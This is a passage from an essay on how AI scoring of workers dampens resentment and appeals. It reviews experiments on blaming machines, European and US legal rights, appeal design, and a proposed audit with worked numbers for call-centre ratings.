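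### What people feel anyway

Danaher describes a scene from the British comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which a hotel owner shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. The audience laughs because everyone knows a car can't deserve a beating, and presumably also because they have felt like doing the same.

People seem to have a similarly divided view of punishing AI. In two studies published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, although they didn't think these agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. And they were reluctant to let AI systems own assets, which the systems would need if punishment meant taking something from them.

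In a 2024 study, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Partly excusing the humans is more worrying for the informal check than a pointless wish to punish a machine, because only the humans could respond to blame. However, both studies asked onlookers about imaginary cases, and a war crime is very different from a lost bonus.

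How much people blame a machine also depends on things that shouldn't matter. Danaher cites a 2006 experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In an earlier study by Hinds and others, people assigned less responsibility to robots that looked less human. Danaher fears that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots that attract the blame. An operator of scoring software might do the same by giving the software a name and a friendly face, and by having it apologize.

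The closest look at resentment towards AI in real life is De Ruiter's interview study of 11 people who had a romance or friendship with an AI companion on ChatGPT or Replika, a companion app. Each person was interviewed twice. They alternated between treating the companion as someone and as something. They tended to become more objective about it during conflicts or malfunctions, though some felt guilty about how they had behaved towards it.

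Most of these people came from online groups for users of AI companions, so they aren't typical, and Mira has no such bond with the software that scores her calls. But their experience suggests that people don't first decide whether a machine is a proper target and then feel accordingly. It also suggests that resentment may fade when the machine does something wrong, because that is when people remember it is a machine.

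Rebera's *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims make sense of harm caused by AI. Someone hit by a self-driving car might start to get angry at the driver and then realize that there isn't one. The car's designers are a possible target, but they only allowed the accident to happen and did not hit anyone. Rebera thinks that not knowing where to direct one's anger can itself be harmful.

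If the argument against resenting machines is correct, Mira's anger at the software is as misplaced as the hotel owner's anger at his car. She may still feel it, and she would be right that she deserved a four. The company still has her $200. It also employs people who chose the software and could listen to her calls, and who can be embarrassed, persuaded or made to work on a Saturday. If she is angry only at the software, she puts no pressure on any of them, even if she is as angry as she would have been at her manager.

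## What can replace or restore the check?

Some remedies for a weakened check are meant to make people react to an AI evaluator as they would to a manager. They show people what the evaluator did, who is responsible and who gains. Other remedies correct bad ratings whether or not anyone is angry.

### Putting a name on the score

If every score came with the name of a manager who answers for it, Mira would know whom to blame, and the manager would have something to lose. Workers in the Minecraft experiment reacted to disappointing ratings from AI-advised human managers much as they did to those from other human managers, so naming a human manager may be enough to keep people reacting.

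The named manager may be unable to change anything. If he approves hundreds of scores an hour without listening to a call, he is only a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system he barely controls. Workers would punish him for the software's mistakes, and the executive who bought the software would be better protected than before.

An Amsterdam court has considered what makes human review of an automated decision meaningful. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes how four Uber drivers challenged the company for closing their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the result.

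An employer could also measure how many mistakes its reviewers correct. If independent experts find 30 mistakes in 1,000 scores and the reviewer corrected only one of them, he isn't really reviewing. Workers may sense this even without the measurement. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points to evidence that human oversight alone may not make an algorithm's decisions seem fairer.

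### Showing people what they lost

Telling people who gains from an AI system's decision can make them more lenient towards the system. The Osaka students were more lenient towards GPT-5.4 when another student might collect its earnings, while Bigman's onlookers lost their leniency towards a biased algorithm when a firm hostile to women had built it. Learning that her company chose a strict setting and keeps the $200 would probably do more to direct Mira's anger at the company than learning that the savings go to its shareholders. This is a guess, because none of these experiments told workers that their own employer had made the software harsh to save money.

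A company could also remind its workers that AI can copy human bias, which may slightly weaken their belief that it is impartial. Chao and Choi recommend explaining this in plain language during training, because too much technical detail confuses people and vague reassurance gives them false confidence. But a general warning makes people more suspicious of every score, including correct ones.

Comparing results is more precise because it can show people which scores look wrong. The English students and the Shipt workers discovered their losses this way. Turki describes another method, used by six Uber drivers. They requested their personal data and information about how Uber's systems affected their work, including ratings, prices and the matching of drivers with passengers. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to hand over specified data and explain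 some of their automated decisions.

The drivers relied on the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Commission has proposed changes that could make it harder for workers to get their data. An employer could refuse a request, for example, by arguing that the worker wanted the data for an employment dispute and not to protect her privacy. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that employers could also delay requests or charge for them. A worker who must prove that she needs her data before she can see it may never find out that she has a case.

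Another EU law, the Pay Transparency Directive, lets workers ask for the average pay of men and women who do the same or equally valuable work. Simpson and Dian-Hansell report in *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It* that only four member states wrote it into national law by the deadline of June 7, 2026. An average would help Mira only up to a point, because her pay will look normal if the software underrates everyone.

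### Why more anger may not be better

Even if these remedies work, they restore a form of justice that was never very fair. Reviving informal punishment would most help people with savings or scarce skills, who need it least.

People also punish according to their prejudices. In an online experiment, the economist Martin Abel found that criticism reduced workers' job satisfaction more when it came from a female manager than from a male one. If workers retaliate in the same pattern, women will suffer more than men for giving fair but low ratings. Software that reduces this resentment does some good.

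Retaliation can also hurt bystanders, as it may have in the tyre dispute in Decatur. A procedure that corrected Mira's rating would be better for her, her supervisor and her callers than an effective way for her to get even.

The best argument for restoring anger is that formal procedures also depend on people demanding them. In 2020 the English government had a grading formula, a regulator and an appeals process, but it abandoned the formula only after students protested. A company may likewise ignore its own audit unless someone protests.

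### Appeals and hearings

An appeal should get Mira her money back without anyone having to give up a Saturday. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) tested whether the chance to speak makes an automated decision seem fairer. Its 1,710 American participants read about a man named John who was seeking a refund for a camera, release on bail before a trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version.

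Participants read about a decision that either a person or an algorithm made about a man named John. Some read that John had a hearing. When the algorithm decided, this meant he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Some also read that the decision followed a flowchart anyone could check, and others that the reasoning was too complex to describe. Everyone rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The researchers then repeated the bail scenario with 5,086 people.

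| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Anyone can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing and clear reasoning together raised perceived fairness by about as much as using an algorithm lowered it, so people thought an algorithm that offered both was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The researchers found no reliable sign that a hearing helped less before a machine than before a person.

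These were onlookers judging an imaginary case, and a real defendant might feel differently about pleading with a computer. It is more troubling that people thought the hearing made the procedure fairer even though John always lost. A company could therefore offer Mira a hearing that never changes a score, and she might be less likely to object than if she had no hearing. To know whether an appeal protects workers, we need to know how often it corrects wrong scores.

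The design of an appeal matters too. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and others in which people thought an algorithm's division of resources was fairer when they could correct or appeal it. It also cites research that found people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. This is a reason not to let the scoring software review its own scores. Social media users who challenged the removal of their posts complained about unclear instructions, no reply and no way to reach a person.

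Appeals also work better for human mistakes than for software mistakes. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which examines responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, found that few of them addressed whether procedures designed to catch human errors and biases would work for algorithms. A reviewer who listens to Mira's call with the bereaved customer might raise her score without checking any others. But if the software marks down every long call, thousands of other scores are wrong for the same reason. A successful appeal should therefore lead the company to check similar cases, including those of workers who never complained.

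### What the law gives workers

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) contains the oldest of the main European rights. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

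If Mira worked in the EU, her software-made rating would be solely automated, since nobody looks at it before payroll. She might still have to argue that losing a $200 bonus is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The company could also take its ratings outside Article 22 by having someone review them. That would be an improvement if the reviewer listened to the calls, but a reviewer who just clicked "approve" would only give the company a loophole. British law now addresses this loophole directly by treating a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it (Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of the UK text, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

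The Commission's proposal could also weaken Article 22. At present, an employer may find it harder to claim that automation is necessary if a person could make the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer defeat the employer's claim. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped this change. Member states agreed their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in November.

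Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to an explanation, even when a person makes the final decision based on an AI's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers high-risk systems in listed fields, including employment. The organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help Mira discover that the software counts call length, but Article 86 does not itself entitle her to a new score.

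It is less clear when workers can rely on this right. It starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the EU kept this general date when it amended the Act in the summer. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment to December 2, 2027. A worker could argue that she already has a right to an explanation, and her employer could reply that no employment system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

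Platform workers stand to gain more. The EU's Platform Work Directive entitles them to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law.

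Only four EU countries, including Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, met the deadline to implement the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Until the other countries pass their own laws, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Even then, the directive wouldn't help Mira, because an insurance company's call centre isn't a platform.

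In the United States, workers' rights depend heavily on the state. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and requires them to tell workers that they use AI for such decisions. Mira's colleagues in Illinois might have a case if the software gave lower scores to people with foreign accents, but this law would give them no remedy if the software underrated everyone equally.

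### Auditing for silence

Most of these rights help only people who use them. Article 86 even limits its right to explanation to people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If Mira accepts her two as a fact about her calls, she won't ask for an explanation or appeal.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* proposes a remedy for this. Its researchers argue that testing AI managers for accuracy and efficiency is not enough, especially where nobody can say for certain how well someone worked. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* calls for auditors also to test whether a system bypasses the social reactions that have helped to limit exploitation. The proposal is brief, but an audit at Mira's company could run like this:

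1. *Set a benchmark.* Auditors draw 1,000 past ratings at random. Several trained people listen to the calls and rate them by the standard in the workers' contracts, without seeing the software's scores.
2. *Count the losses.* The auditors work out how many ratings were too low and how much bonus money the workers lost.
3. *Count the objections.* They check how many of the underrated workers complained or appealed, and compare this with the share who did so when managers gave the ratings.
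4. *Ask about fairness.* Workers report what rating they expected and how fair the actual one seemed. It is a warning sign if disappointing ratings lower felt fairness much less than they did under managers, as happened with the rule-based AI in Minecraft.
5. *Change the label.* In a separate paid exercise, volunteers receive the same low rating, and the auditors tell half of them that it came from a manager and half that it came from software. This shows whether the label itself makes people quieter, which a comparison of different years cannot.

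Suppose the auditors get the following results for the managers and two possible programs, and every worker who contests a wrong rating gets the $200 back.

| | Managers | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that are too low, out of 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of these that workers contest | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong ratings that nobody contests | 70 | 88 | 44 |
| Bonus money lost for good | $14,000 | $17,600 | **$8,800** |

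Program A is as accurate as the managers, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But workers lose $3,600 more under Program A than under the managers because they object less. Program B discourages objections just as much but makes half as many mistakes, so workers end up better off than under the managers. An auditor who rejected every system that workers seldom complain about would reject the best option here. Low complaint rates are a reason to look for mistakes, but they don't prove that a system exploits people.

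The audit's value depends on its benchmark. If auditors only compared the software with past managers, they would repeat the managers' mistakes. Several people should therefore rate the calls separately, and workers should have a say in what earns a rating of four.

Tracking appeals, complaints and resignations is cheaper than a full audit, and Chao and Choi suggest also counting applicants who withdraw. These figures are hard to interpret on their own. A fall in appeals could mean that the ratings have improved or that workers have stopped looking for mistakes, and the only way to find out is to review the calls again.

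A company also has little reason to look for underpayments that nobody has noticed. Chao and Choi warn that organisations may spend too little on checking AI because it already feels fair, including to senior leaders. A union can make the checks compulsory by writing them into a contract. It can demand the data, choose some of the raters and negotiate the standard before anyone receives a score. Platform workers have found it hard to organise even a brief stoppage, but a union with a contract doesn't have to rally workers again over every wrong rating.

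In 2023, Virginia Doellgast and colleagues described how worker representatives in Germany and Norway negotiated limits on companies' use of software to monitor and manage call-centre staff. The representatives could use legal rights to be consulted, which many American workers lack. Under a contract like that, Mira's company might have to correct her two even if she never suspected it was wrong.
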